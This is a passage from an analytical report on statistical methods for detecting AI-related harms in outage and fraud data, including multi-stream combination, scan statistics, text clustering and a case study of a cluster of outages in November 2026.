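combined score = (1.5 + 1.5 + 1.5) / √3 = 2.6

A combined score that high occurs by chance only about once in 210 days. Random variation in independent streams partly cancels out, while a shared rise adds up in full.

If the streams are correlated, less of the variation cancels. For n streams with a pairwise correlation of ρ, the team has to divide by √(n + n(n − 1)ρ) instead. For three streams with a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is √6 and the combined score falls to 1.8, which occurs by chance about one day in 30. A team that overlooked the correlation and set its threshold for one false alert in 100 days would get one about every 20 days.

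Correlation also limits the value of extra streams. A hundred independent streams, each 1.5 standard deviations above its mean, would have a combined score of 15. With a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, the score would be 2.1, and further streams would hardly raise it.

### Ordinary reasons for streams to rise together

Outages, fraud and break-ins are likely to be correlated even when AI plays no part. If a large cloud provider fails, the banks and shops that rent its computers fail too. Outage reports rise, some payments go through twice, and some customers report the second charge as fraud. News of a major break-in can raise fraud reports as well as break-in reports, because customers check their accounts.

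One event can also enter several streams. For example, a ransomware attack on a payment processor may appear on a public tracker as an outage, in a regulator's records as a break-in and at the banks as a batch of complaints. The team would then count one attack as three pieces of evidence.

Streams can also move in opposite directions. During a long payment outage, fraud complaints may fall because criminals can't move money either. If outages are 3 standard deviations above their baseline and the other two streams are each 1 below theirs, the combined score is only 0.6, so the outage barely shows.

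The team can remove part of the correlation by adjusting each stream for weekdays and seasons before combining them, as *Public Health Monitoring Tools for Multiple Data Streams* (Burkom, Murphy and colleagues) recommends. It can estimate the rest from past data. But the correlation is probably highest just after a major news story, so an average over ordinary days would underestimate it when it matters most.

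Another approach is to monitor the ratios between streams. Reis, Kohane and Mandl (2007), in *An Epidemiological Network Model for Disease Outbreak Detection*, compared 15 streams from five hospitals, which gave 210 ratios. Their method raises an alert when one stream is unusually high relative to the others, and is meant to ignore general surges. For example, emergency visits in Sydney rose 5% during the 2000 Olympics, but the share due to injuries barely changed, from 21.50% a year earlier to 21.53%. A team could use ratios to ignore a rise in all reports after a news story, but would also miss a faulty update that raised failures everywhere by the same proportion.

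### Adding scores or multiplying probabilities

Fisher's method combines p-values instead of scores. It calculates

−2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution with 2n degrees of freedom, which describes how large the sum gets by chance if the streams are independent. A stream 1.5 standard deviations high has a p-value of 0.067. Three of them give a sum of 16.2 and a combined p-value of 0.013.

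Which method works best depends on how many streams rise. The simplest alternative is to take the smallest p-value and multiply it by the number of streams:

| Method | Combined p-value, three streams 1.5 high | Combined p-value, one stream 3 high and two at baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Added scores | 0.005 | 0.042 |
| Fisher's method | 0.013 | 0.014 |
| Smallest p-value × 3 | 0.20 | 0.004 |

Adding scores works best when every stream rises slightly, and taking the smallest p-value works best when one stream rises sharply. Fisher's method is a compromise between the two, and it makes it harder for a low stream to cancel a high one. In the payment outage, Fisher's method gives a p-value of 0.03, while adding scores gives 0.28. *Data fusion for automated non-destructive inspection*, an engineering paper, argues that a cautious inspector should choose a rule that prevents one high p-value from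 hiding a low one.

Burkom and colleagues tested several methods on eight simulated streams, each with an average of 100 events a day. They set every method to give one false alert in six weeks. They then added either an outbreak that peaked at one standard deviation to all eight streams, or an outbreak that peaked at two standard deviations to one stream. The table shows the share of outbreaks that each method detected.

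| Method | All streams, independent | All streams, correlation 0.5 | One stream, independent | One stream, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest p-value | 40% | 60% | 32% | 63% |
| Fisher's method | 85% | 37% | 39% | 22% |
| Sum of p-values | 87% | 23% | 25% | 14% |
| Hotelling's T² | 44% | 48% | 24% | 18% |
| Multivariate EWMA | 39% | 46% | 15% | 11% |

Fisher's method more than doubled the sensitivity to an outbreak that affected all the streams when they were independent, but when they were correlated it did worse than using the smallest p-value, which does not combine evidence. Each figure comes from only 100 simulated outbreaks, so differences of a few points mean little, but this reversal is far too large to be due to chance.

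Hotelling's T² measures how far the day's counts, taken together, lie from their usual pattern, including the usual correlation between streams. For two streams with a correlation of 0.5, the p-value is 0.22 if both are 1.5 standard deviations high, but 0.01 if one is 1.5 high and the other 1.5 low, because streams that usually move together have moved apart. T² therefore also raises alerts for changes unrelated to a rise in harm.

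A multivariate CUSUM adds up such evidence over time. In a common version, each stream has a running total of its excesses over its expected level. Every day the algorithm shrinks all the totals towards zero and raises an alert when their combined distance from zero passes a threshold. *Early detection of influenza outbreaks*, an evaluation of Washington DC's system, found that the best amount of shrinkage depended heavily on the data, especially the number of streams. A team that added a fourth stream would probably have to retune the alarm.

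Companies can use some of these methods without revealing their counts, which many would consider commercially sensitive. *Federated epidemic surveillance* (Lyu, Rosenfeld and Wilder, 2025) tested a design in which each hospital checks its own COVID-19 admissions for a rise of more than 30% and shares only the p-value. At a predictive value of 90%, adding scores derived from the p-values reproduced 95% of the alerts that an alarm on the pooled counts would have raised. The largest hospital in each area reproduced only 62% on its own. For insurance claims, where counts were smaller and spread over more sites, Fisher's method reproduced 76%. These figures measure agreement with the pooled alarm, not how many alerts were real outbreaks. Still, banks that refuse to share failure counts could lose little by sharing p-values instead.

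### Voting among alarms

Voting is simpler still. If three independent streams each give a false alert once in 100 days, two or more will do so on the same day only about once in nine years. But a vote ignores how close each stream came to its threshold. In the three-stream example, no stream would cross its threshold, so the vote would not raise an alert. Even if the team loosened the thresholds until a two-out-of-three vote gave one false alert in 100 days, each stream would have to be 1.56 standard deviations above normal to count.

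A team can also run several algorithms on the same stream and take a vote among them. Texier, Alldoji and colleagues combined six in *Using decision fusion methods to improve outbreak detection in disease surveillance* (2019): C1, C2, C3, CUSUM, EWMA and the original Farrington method. They simulated 20 series of 20 years each (146,000 days in total), with baselines ranging from 1 to 30 cases a day. The outbreaks had 10 to 100 cases, lasted 12 days and followed the shape of a real norovirus outbreak.

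The researchers compared two kinds of vote with three methods that used five years of simulated data to learn how much to rely on each algorithm. The table leaves out three of the weaker single algorithms and one learned method, a decision tree that performed about as well as the other two.

| Method | Outbreaks detected | Positive predictive value | Average days to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWMA alone | 89% | 37% | 5.3 |
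| Farrington alone | 86% | 51% | 5.2 |
| CUSUM alone | 83% | 49% | 5.1 |
| Majority vote | 82% | 61% | 5.3 |
| Weighted vote | 78% | 66% | 5.4 |
| Logistic regression | 65% | 90% | 7.2 |
| Bayesian network | 66% | 90% | 6.8 |

Combining algorithms greatly reduced false alerts, but it missed more outbreaks and was slightly slower than using single algorithms. Voting methods added almost no delay, while the learned methods took about two days longer than the fastest algorithm.

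The 90% predictive value also depends on the share of outbreak days in the simulated data, which was about 10%. If the share were 0.1%, the same sensitivity and false-alert rate would give a predictive value of about 7.5%, compared with roughly 1% for Farrington alone. That is still a large improvement, but most alerts would be false.

All six algorithms used the same counts, so we can't tell from this study how much a second or third stream would add. A simulation of flu-like illness in rural China, *Evaluation of Outbreak Detection Performance Using Multi-Stream Syndromic Surveillance for Influenza-Like Illness*, combined clinic visits, medicine purchases and school absences. The combined streams were more sensitive than single streams, but mainly at settings where more than one ordinary day in ten produced a false alert, and few teams could investigate that many alerts.

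### Modelling a shared cause

A Bayesian model starts from possible causes and calculates how likely each one is, given all the streams. Suppose that on any day there is a 0.1% chance that a supplier has released a faulty update and a 2% chance that a cloud provider has failed. (For simplicity, both never happen on the same day.) The team assumes these chances of a high count:

| Cause | High outage count | High fraud count |
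|---|---|---|
| Faulty update | 60% | 40% |
| Provider failure | 95% | 60% |
| Neither | 5% | 5% |

If both counts are high, the model multiplies the two chances in each row by the initial probability of the cause. This gives a probability of 81% for the provider failure and 1.7% for the faulty update. If the provider's records then show that its systems worked normally, the probability of a faulty update rises to 9%.

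Suppose the failures are concentrated among one supplier's customers. If a faulty update produces that pattern half the time, and it occurs only 1% of the time otherwise, the probability of a faulty update rises to 83%. Two facts that distinguished the update from other causes did more to identify it than the extra stream did.

This approach treats a shared cloud provider as a possible explanation instead of a nuisance correlation. Its weakness is that it needs probabilities, and there are too few confirmed AI-caused incidents to estimate them with confidence.

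### Searching thousands of places and time windows

The methods so far combine streams the team chose in advance, whereas a scan statistic searches for the combination with the strongest evidence. *A Space–Time Permutation Scan Statistic for Disease Outbreak Detection* (Kulldorff, Heffernan and colleagues, 2005) applied one to emergency-room visits in New York. It searched for clusters in circles up to 5 kilometres in radius and time windows of one to seven days. Each combination of a circle and a window is a possible outbreak.

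The method needs no population figures. It calculates the expected number of cases in each area from the previous 30 days:

expected cases = area's share of all cases × city's cases that day

If an area usually has 2% of the city's diarrhoea visits and the city has 500 today, the area should have 10. The researchers calculated this separately for each day of the week, so a hospital that is always busy on Sundays would not trigger an alert every Sunday.

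The method then scores each circle and window by how much better an outbreak explains the data than chance does. For a small part of the city with c observed and μ expected cases, the score is approximately

c × ln(c / μ) − (c − μ)

The log-likelihood ratio is 9.3 for 63 cases against 34.7 expected. It is only 7.0 for 10 cases against 2.3 expected, although that is a much larger relative increase.

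With thousands of overlapping windows, some will have high scores by chance. To correct for this, the computer shuffles the dates of the cases among their locations, which preserves the total for each place and each day but breaks up any real cluster. It searches each shuffled dataset the same way and records the highest score. After 999 shuffles, it ranks the real highest score among the 999 others. A score in the top 50 of the 1,000 has a p-value of 0.05 or less. The comparison is fair because the computer had as many chances to find a cluster by luck in each shuffled dataset as in the real one.

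Accurate expected counts matter as much as the shuffling. The team tried a simpler scan that used the count from a week earlier as the expected count, and this scan found at least one "significant" cluster on every day of the year.

Kulldorff and colleagues tested the method on a year of past diarrhoea visits. They ran two analyses, one by patients' home addresses and one by hospital, and set a threshold that should give one false alert a year in each. They got eight alerts instead of the two expected by chance. The strongest alert, on 9 February 2002, was for the cluster of 63 cases and came one day before a sharp citywide rise that was probably due to rotavirus. Two other alerts came just before a norovirus outbreak in November.

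The researchers later matched these clusters to citywide outbreaks, whereas Balter and colleagues linked none of the city's local alerts to an outbreak. A cluster that appears a day before a seasonal epidemic may be an early sign of it, but staff who see only the cluster cannot yet know that.

The method has two limits that matter for outages and fraud. When New York first tried it, missing data from some hospitals caused several false alerts, and a company that stops reporting could also cause them. The scan also cannot detect an outbreak that begins everywhere at once, because each area's share of the cases stays the same.

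### What replaces distance for software

People who live close together may drink the same water, but two banks on the same street may have no software in common. Banks on different continents may fail on the same day because they installed the same update. For software, "near" could mean having the same supplier, AI model, library (a package of reusable code) or version of an update.

*Semantic Scan* (Maurya, Dyer and colleagues, 2016) reports that researchers have extended scan statistics beyond circles on a map to networks of connected items. A regulator could use these to search every group of banks that share a supplier, library or update, over windows of one to seven days.

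Suppose 100 banks each have 100 failures a day, and a faulty library causes 15 extra failures at each of the ten banks that use it:

| Count monitored | Baseline | Extra failures | Standard deviations above baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| One affected bank | 100 | 15 | 1.5 |
| All 100 banks | 10,000 | 150 | 1.5 |
| The ten banks with the library | 1,000 | 150 | 4.7 |

The group would raise an alert, although neither the single bank nor the national total would. Even if the regulator searched 500 groups and seven time windows, a result this extreme would occur by chance on fewer than one day in 100, provided the failures are independent.

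Analysts may also need to count time from when each bank installed an update, rather than by calendar date. Companies often release an update to a few customers first and the rest over several weeks, so the resulting failures would be spread over weeks even if they all happened about the same number of days after installation.

All of this requires a list of which software each bank uses, including software inside its suppliers' products. If almost every bank uses the same AI model, the regulator has no unaffected group for comparison.

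More ways of grouping also mean more false clusters to rule out, and shuffling is not always the best way to do that. Kulessa and colleagues tested three versions of an algorithm that searches pairs of patient characteristics. In all three, ranking days by their smallest p-value worked better than using 1,000 shuffles. One possible reason is that with only 1,000 shuffles, a very unusual day and an extremely unusual one can get the same score.

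### Finding new clusters in text

Analysts may not know in advance which supplier or type of error to count. Pre-syndromic surveillance looks for new clusters in free text without predefined categories. Unlike Miami's searches for words such as "meningitis", it does not require anyone to choose the words first.

Nobles, Lall and colleagues (2022), in *Presyndromic surveillance for improved detection of emerging public health threats*, describe a system called MUSES, which works as follows:

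1. It learns 25 ordinary topics from past emergency-room complaints. A topic is a set of words that tend to occur together, such as "vomiting", "nausea" and "diarrhea".
2. It keeps those topics fixed and learns 25 new ones from the latest complaints. Since the old topics already account for familiar complaints, the new ones tend to pick up unfamiliar words or combinations.
3. It assigns each complaint to the topic that fits it best.
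4. It scans for an unusual number of complaints on a new topic, by hospital, age group, sex and time of arrival, and uses randomisation to correct for the number of searches.

An alternative version, *Spatial Semantic Scan* (2015), learns the new topics and the affected places together, so the location of complaints can help define a topic.

Nobles and colleagues ran MUSES on 28 million visits to New York hospitals. City health staff judged its 500 highest-scoring clusters without knowing which method had found them. They considered 320 meaningful, compared with 246 for a method that looked for unusual single words. One cluster was nine people who had drunk tainted coffee, a category that few health departments would think to create.

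But meaningful clusters were often useless to the staff. Among the top 200, only 26 were highly relevant to public health, and 28 were car accidents. When staff could tell the system which topics to ignore or keep watching, it found 49 highly relevant clusters in nine months, compared with 32 without feedback. It also showed them only 3 clusters like those they had dismissed, rather than the 78 it showed without feedback.

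The researchers also ran MUSES on data from the first wave of COVID-19. At least 30 of the 33 highest-scoring clusters were related to the disease, but the earliest came in mid-March 2020, more than two weeks after the city's first confirmed case. This is good evidence that MUSES can describe a large outbreak, but not that it would have given the first warning.

In outage tickets, such a system might find that one supplier's customers had begun to mention "refund", "duplicate" and "assistant" together. No single word would be new, but the combination might point to an AI agent that issued refunds twice. In fraud complaints, it might find a new story, such as a video call from a relative followed by a request to move savings. Investigators would still have to determine whether AI had produced the video.

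New product names and software upgrades would cause false clusters, as changes to hospital record systems can. If companies described the same fault in different words, the system might split it into several topics and miss it. A scammer could vary the script, though victims might still tell the same basic story.

Failures that people describe in familiar words would be the hardest to find this way. If an AI-written update stops a payment system and every ticket reads "site down", MUSES would probably assign the tickets to an ordinary outage topic, which its standard scan leaves out. The team would need to count that topic too, and would again be looking for a rise in a routine total.

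## Could outage data have revealed AI's role in the failures of November 2026?

Between 12 and 17 November 2026, Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the bank JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA) had serious technical failures. News outlets soon linked some of these failures to rushed fixes for security flaws that AI had found. Each failure looked fairly routine on its own, so the week is a good test of whether outage totals could have revealed more than the individual cases did.

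### What each kind of outage data misses

User complaints are the fastest public source of outage data. Downdetector is a website where people report outages in apps and online services. Part of its appeal is that no US agency publishes a running count of outages (Gioino 2026, *‘The whole internet screams at once’*). But these reports don't show what caused a failure, and users may blame the wrong company. When a software bug at Chase kept Wells Fargo customers from their money, many of them would naturally have complained about Wells Fargo. The site also misses systems that the public doesn't use, such as the NSA's classified network.

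Network measurements don't depend on user complaints, so news coverage can't inflate them. ThousandEyes' *Internet Outages Map* (2026) covers internet providers, public clouds, edge networks (servers placed close to users) and major online services. Such measurements are better at detecting broken connections than faults inside an application, such as a bug that delays a bank's payments while its website loads normally.

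Company status pages give an outage's official start time and some idea of its extent. On 6 November, for example, Cloudflare reported a partial outage in 20 locations that had begun at 10:45 UTC, according to outages.live's *Cloudflare* (2026). The company said it was investigating and gave no cause. Companies decide what to post, so a count of notices partly measures how open they are.

Post-mortems, the reports that engineers write after a failure, are the best public source on causes, but they are slow and voluntary. Microsoft published its final report eight days after its outage began, and many companies never publish one. Post-mortems also usually cover only the technical fault. They may explain that an update contained an error without explaining why the company installed the update that week.

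US banks must notify their federal regulator within 36 hours of determining that they have had a serious computer failure, which can include a failed upgrade that cuts off customers. The rule sets no standard form for these reports, and regulators keep them confidential. A regulator could therefore count bank failures fairly quickly, but it would have to ask each bank whether AI was involved.

### Failures that people notice before monitors do

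Companies also have internal monitors that raise an alert when something goes wrong. These work less well for AI services than for others. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* compared Microsoft's generative-AI incidents from June 2020 to February 2024 with incidents in its other cloud services:

| | Generative-AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
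| Incidents that people reported | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| Incidents that monitors reported | 61.7% | 86.3% |
| False alarms among monitors' reports | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| False alarms among people's reports | 6.6% | 4.8% |

The people were engineers and customers. One reason for the gap is that engineers had adapted many of the monitors from other kinds of service. A typical monitor raised an alert if more than 4% of calls to a service failed within an hour. Such a monitor would not detect 14.5% of the severe AI incidents that the researchers examined closely, because the service returned an answer without any error, but the answer was poor or a content filter had malfunctioned.

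The 38.3% leaves out failures that nobody reported, so it is not the share of AI failures that monitors miss. It may also be out of date, since almost half of the AI services were still in development or preview. Even so, it is a good reason to collect complaints as well as automatic measurements.

The researchers could pick out the AI incidents because Microsoft's records named the service involved and because they could search incident titles for terms such as "GPT". The study covers only failures of AI services, not outages that AI helped to cause in other systems.

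### Six failures and their stated causes

| Organisation | Date | What failed | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 12–13 November | Email, Teams and other services, for almost 24 hours | A hidden Windows defect that appeared under heavy load |
| FAA | 13 November | The air traffic control network; most departures stopped for nearly five hours | Two incompatible types of router, according to the contractor |
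| JPMorgan Chase | 16 November | Banking transactions, including some at other banks | A software bug |
| United Airlines | 16 November | Departures, for about 90 minutes | A separate technology failure |
| Apple | 17 November | Apple Pay, iCloud, the App Store and other services | A faulty internal update |
| NSA | 17 November | A classified internal communications network | A disruption during scheduled maintenance |

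Sellers (2026) gives the details about United and the NSA in a newsletter article, *FAA, NSA, Banks, Apple Pay, Outages*, and also tried to work out how unusual the week was. The NSA said its mission-critical operations kept working.

The Microsoft outage was by far the largest in the complaint data. Downdetector received at least 1,000 reports from each of more than 90 countries and territories (Kehoe, *Microsoft Outage Exposes Concentration Risks in Digital Infrastructure*, 2026). By 16 November, Microsoft had said that three separate problems had coincided, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026).

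Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), dated 20 November, states that the defect affected the gateway servers for the company's email service, and only in a configuration that this service used. Planned maintenance had reduced capacity at the same time as traffic from Teams had shifted to the email gateways and North American use was at its daily peak. Microsoft says its systems could normally cope with all three, but the defect made overloaded servers stop responding.

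Investigators took longer to explain the FAA's failure. On 15 November the agency said that about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds had flooded its network. AirNav Radar's *FAA Investigates Arkansas and Texas Sites After Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026) reports that the network recovered once the contractor, L3Harris, blocked two sites. L3Harris had been installing a new router at one of them, a radio station in El Dorado, Arkansas. The head of the FAA called the work routine maintenance.

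On 30 November L3Harris said that two types of router were incompatible and that moving a circuit from copper wire to fibre had made the problem worse. It has asked the manufacturer for a software change, according to Hanson's *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (2026). *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the equipment maker HPE disputes the blame. An unnamed person familiar with the inquiry told the Washington Post that investigators had made no final determination, according to *L3Harris Says Router Incompatibility Triggered FAA Nationwide Ground Stop* (EconoTimes, 2026).

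None of the six stated causes mentions AI, but some are much more compatible with its involvement than others. There are few ways AI could have contributed to a conflict between routers during a cable upgrade. It could more easily have contributed to "a software bug" or "a faulty internal update", because it might have written the code or found the flaw that the update was meant to fix. "Scheduled maintenance" could include almost any change.

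### The case that rushed patches were to blame

Three people familiar with private talks told the Washington Sun that Wall Street executives and the NSA had blamed the outages on rushed patches, or software fixes, for flaws that AI had found. They had reportedly told members of Congress that the patches temporarily overwhelmed their systems. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises the report and explains the rush. Banks and agencies know that attackers have similar AI tools, so they want to fix each flaw before someone exploits it.

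Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, gave a similar account in public. His spokesperson told Forlini that botched patching was linked to the NSA outage and the "banking outages". This claim is narrower than the headlines suggested, since it leaves out Microsoft, the FAA and Apple.

People who work in security found the explanation believable. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that staff don't always have time to test every update fully. Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to join 3,000 of its own staff in patching flaws that an Anthropic model had exposed. The chief executive of Palo Alto Networks blamed "a deluge of patches" for some of the outages, although his company sells security products and gains from concern about the problem.

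Microsoft's patch counts are the best public figures on the size of the workload. Its monthly update fixed about 1,400 security flaws in October 2026, roughly eight times the 170 or so fixed a year earlier, according to Wall Street Journal figures that Stanciuc cites. Microsoft normally releases these updates on the second Tuesday of the month, which in November was the 10th, two days before the first failure. The timing is suggestive but weak evidence, because about one day in ten is a release day or one of the two days after it.

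The patch counts, like counts of recorded vulnerabilities, measure how many flaws people have to deal with, not how many systems fail as a result. Microsoft also bundles its fixes, so a bank that installs a monthly update with 1,400 fixes doesn't make eight times as many separate changes as it did when the update had 170. Downdetector showed few large outages in October, the month of the record update, but banks may install fixes weeks after their release, so this doesn't rule out a delayed effect.

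Administration officials said the outages were not connected. Tri States Public Radio's *What's going on with all the tech outages?* (2026) reported no evidence that they were connected, coordinated or caused by cyberattacks. Crosscheck's fact-check *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress* (2026) rated the patching claim misleading because the explanations from the FAA, JPMorgan and the NSA contradicted it.

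I think that verdict is right about the FAA but too strong about the other two. A patch can contain a software bug, and an agency can install a patch during scheduled maintenance. The official view that the failures were unconnected is also compatible with Warner's account. If two banks rush out different patches and both fail, neither failure causes the other, but the pressure to patch has made both more likely.

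On the other hand, the patching account rests mainly on unnamed sources and a politician's office. Executives who have to explain an outage to Congress may prefer blaming AI to blaming their own testing. Public statements have the opposite bias, because a bank has little reason to say it is struggling to keep up with security flaws.

### Four large outages in a week

Downdetector's owner defines a large outage as one that draws more than 50,000 US reports for a single company in a day. On average it sees slightly more than one a week, and it counted four in the week of the failures. If large outages are independent and average 1.1 a week, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of each total:

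| Large outages in a week | Chance | Expected weeks per year | Weeks in the past year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 10% | 5.2 | – |
| 4 or more | 2.6% | 1.3 | At least 3 |
| 5 or more | 0.5% | 0.3 | 2 |

A week like this one should therefore happen once or twice a year. An alarm set to give one false alert per 100 weeks would not have gone off, because it would have needed five large outages.

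The last column suggests that even 2.6% is too low. Christmas week and a week in June both had more than four large outages, although the formula predicts such a week only about once in three and a half years. Large outages seem to cluster, producing the same overdispersion found in disease counts. If the variance were 1.5 times the mean, nearly three weeks a year would have four or more large outages.

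The choice of days also matters. Journalists chose the seven days after the event, ending with Tuesday 17 November, the day Apple's services failed. A team that checked every seven-day period, rather than fixed weeks, would find four or more independent outages about three times a year.

Mark Giles, research director at Downdetector's parent company, told Gioino that the week looked like "a bit of a coincidence". Apart from the pandemic years, he said, outages in Downdetector's US and UK data have fallen since about 2022. The total for the previous 30 days was also typical. This is fair evidence against a large rise in major outages, but weaker evidence about small ones. The long decline could also partly reflect changes in how many people use the site, since the threshold of 50,000 reports is fixed.

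The number of complaints looked much more dramatic. Downdetector received 6.4 million US reports that week, four times the usual number of about 1.6 million. Microsoft alone drew nearly 3.9 million, equal to about four fifths of the increase. Chase drew about 90,000, which was 165 times its normal level, but Microsoft's failure added as much to the national total as 43 failures of that size. An alarm on the total would certainly have gone off, and it would have led investigators to a Windows defect.

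If a rushed patch did cause the failure at Chase, the week would have had three large outages without the patch, instead of four. Weeks with at least three happen about five times a year. The count would have looked fairly ordinary with or without the AI-related failure.

Even a lasting increase would take a long time to show in this count. Suppose patches caused 5% of large outages a year ago and such outages have since become eight times as common. The total would rise by about 35%, from 1.1 to nearly 1.5 a week. By the square-root rule, a team that added up the weekly counts and accepted a 1% chance of a false alert would need about 40 weeks of data to have an even chance of detecting the increase.

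### Nine failures in six days

Sellers reached a far more striking result. He counted significant disruptions at nationally important institutions, and he counted each underlying failure once, however many services it affected. The second rule is good because it stops a single fault at Chase from being counted as four or five bank outages.

He found seven such failures in roughly the 90 days before 12 November, and never more than two within six days. He then counted nine from 12 to 17 November. These were the six described above, plus failures at the payroll company Workday, the hotel chain Marriott and Amazon Web Services, which he added to his original list later.

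Seven failures in 90 days is an average of 0.47 per six days. If failures are independent, the chance of nine or more in a given six-day period is about two in a billion. Downdetector's data gave a probability of 2.6% for almost the same days, more than ten million times as high. Most of the difference comes from how people chose and counted the events.

Downdetector and Sellers define incidents differently. Downdetector requires 50,000 complaints about one company, while Sellers required a significant disruption at an important institution, which is a matter of judgement. The NSA's network met his definition, although it could never meet Downdetector's.

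**The earlier search was probably weaker.** Five of the seven earlier failures Sellers found were at the cloud and network providers Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Cloudflare. The other two affected air traffic control in Britain and the north-eastern United States. None was at an individual bank, airline, hotel chain or payroll company, but four of the nine November failures were. US airlines probably had at least one 90-minute technology problem in the previous three months, but such problems probably got little coverage until a run of outages made them interesting. At its average rate, Downdetector would have counted about 14 large outages in 90 days, twice as many as Sellers found.

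**Sellers chose the window afterwards.** It starts on the day of the first failure and ends on the day of the last. The same article could have appeared after a cluster in March or July, so the fairer question is how likely such a cluster is at some point in a year. The table shows how the answer changes if his search missed some of the earlier failures:

| Share of earlier failures that Sellers found | Nine or more in a six-day period fixed in advance | Nine or more in some six-day period during a year |
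|---|---|---|
| All | 2 in a billion | 1 in a million |
| Half | 1 in 1.6 million | 1 in 3,500 |
| One in five | 1 in 1,400 | 1 in 5 |

Nobody knows which row is right, but a plausible weakness in the search, together with the choice of window, can turn odds of two in a billion into something that might happen one year in five.

Some of the failures may depend on one another, because institutions share cloud providers, software and maintenance calendars. If three of the nine failures were side effects of the others, only six would be independent. Even with Sellers's original baseline and a fixed window, the chance of six or more is about 1 in 100,000, which is about 5,000 times the chance of nine or more.

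Another comparison counts only cloud providers, networks and air traffic control in both periods. November then has three failures, at Microsoft, the FAA and Amazon Web Services. There were seven in the previous 90 days. At that rate, the chance of three or more in six days is 1.2%, close to the Downdetector result. If Apple also counts as a cloud provider, the chance drops to about 1 in 700. That one doubtful case changes the result by a factor of almost nine, so I wouldn't put much weight on any single figure.

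These corrections don't show that the cluster was a coincidence. All the calculations estimate how likely the week would be if failures were independent, so a very low probability would mean only that they probably weren't independent. A shared cloud provider or a rush to install patches could make failures cluster.

### Sixty-seven services in one day

On 17 November Downdetector flagged problems at 67 US services, the most on any day of the year. A typical day had 16. If services failed independently, the standard deviation would be 4 and the highest daily count in a year would be just under 30. The count of 67 is nearly 13 of those standard deviations above a typical day.

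Dependence between services can explain the 67 flags, though no reasonable choice of window can. A single faulty update led users to report problems with Apple Pay, iCloud, the App Store and Apple Support. Other companies' apps rely on Apple to take payments or store data, so their users would have reported problems with those apps too. If Apple's failure led to 45 of the flags, the other 22 would be only 1.5 standard deviations above normal. Giles described this effect, saying that when a service at the foundation of the internet fails, complaints appear across the whole internet at once.

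A bad patch in widely used software could produce the same pattern, with many services failing on the same day for one reason. To tell the two apart, an analyst would need to know what the 67 services had in common. A map of which services depend on Apple might explain most of the flags. A large remaining group whose members had all installed the same security fix that week would be a strong lead.

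The count of flagged services would still have been the most useful of the three Downdetector figures for an early alarm, because it rises when a problem is widespread, while one very large failure can dominate total complaints. But the count would have drawn attention first to Apple, whose failure was already obvious to millions of people.

### Records that could separate the two explanations

The evidence favours coincidence for the week as a whole. The FAA and Microsoft have given detailed causes that differ from each other, and four large outages in a week is within the normal range. AI-related patching is a more plausible cause of the failures at the banks and the NSA, where the public explanations are brief and people with inside knowledge reportedly blamed patches. It could have caused one or two of the week's failures while several others were unrelated.

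Each additional week of Downdetector data would add only a little evidence. If the rate of large outages had doubled to 2.2 a week, the following week would still have a 35% chance of having none or one, compared with 70% at the normal rate. One such week would therefore be only two-to-one evidence for coincidence.

Records of what each organisation was changing would help much more. For every serious outage, investigators would need to know:

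- whether anyone had changed the system in the previous day or two, and whether the change was a security fix
- who or what had found the flaw
- how long staff had tested the fix, and how long they would normally have taken
- how many similar fixes the organisation had installed without trouble

Suppose there are normally 15 large outages a quarter, and an average of 1.5 of them come within a day of an emergency security fix. If failures of this kind quadruple, there will be about six of them and the total will rise to about 20. A total of 20 or more would happen by chance in one quarter out of eight, so few people would take much notice, but six or more outages soon after emergency fixes would happen by chance less than once in 200 quarters.

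The last item on the list is the denominator, the number of emergency fixes installed. If organisations install eight times as many, more outages will occur soon after a fix by chance, even if the fixes are harmless. Investigators would have to compare the failure rate just after a fix with the rate on other days at the same organisation. They could also compare banks that cut their testing time with banks that did not. If rushed patching is to blame, the extra failures should be concentrated at the banks that cut testing and should become rarer as the backlog shrinks, which Steinhauer expects to happen eventually.

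JPMorgan, the NSA and their suppliers probably hold most of these records already, but no outsider can put them together. The United States once had a body that might have tried, the Cyber Safety Review Board, which brought officials and private experts together to study major cyber incidents and publish what they learned. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed all its members in January 2025. Even a full board might have struggled, because it could not compel companies to hand over records, and a failed patch with no attacker might not have counted as a cyber incident.

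## What can fraud data show about AI-enabled scams?

Fraud leaves many more records than outages do. Consumers and banks in the United States and Britain report millions of cases a year, so even a rise of a few per cent might stand out. But these records classify a fraud by the story that fooled the victim or how the money moved, and seldom by whether the fraudster used AI.

### Four main records

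The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, collects complaints from the public and from other organisations. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center takes complaints online and publishes totals in its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). US banks file suspicious activity reports with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network. British banks and card companies report losses to their trade body, UK Finance, which publishes them in its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026).

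| Record | Latest annual figures | Delay | AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC complaints | 3 million fraud reports and $15.9 billion lost in 2025 | Totals came out in March 2026 | Not a main category |
| FBI complaints | 1.01 million complaints and $20.9 billion lost in 2025 | Totals came out in April 2026 | Since 2025, if the complaint mentions AI |
| Suspicious activity reports | About 4.6 million in fiscal year 2023, for all kinds of suspicion | Banks have 30 days from detection, or 60 if they have no suspect | Banks can add a key term for deepfakes |
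| UK Finance | 4.06 million cases and £1.28 billion lost in 2025 | Totals came out in June 2026 | Not a category |

Most fraud victims never appear in the complaint data. According to *Five Fraud Stats From 2025* (2026), law enforcement agencies believe that only 2% to 6.7% of victims report their losses. The FTC has estimated that consumers lost $196 billion in a year when they reported losing $12.5 billion. When so few victims report, a small change in the reporting rate can have a large effect on the totals. If the share of victims who report rose from 5% to 6%, complaints would rise by 20% without any more fraud.

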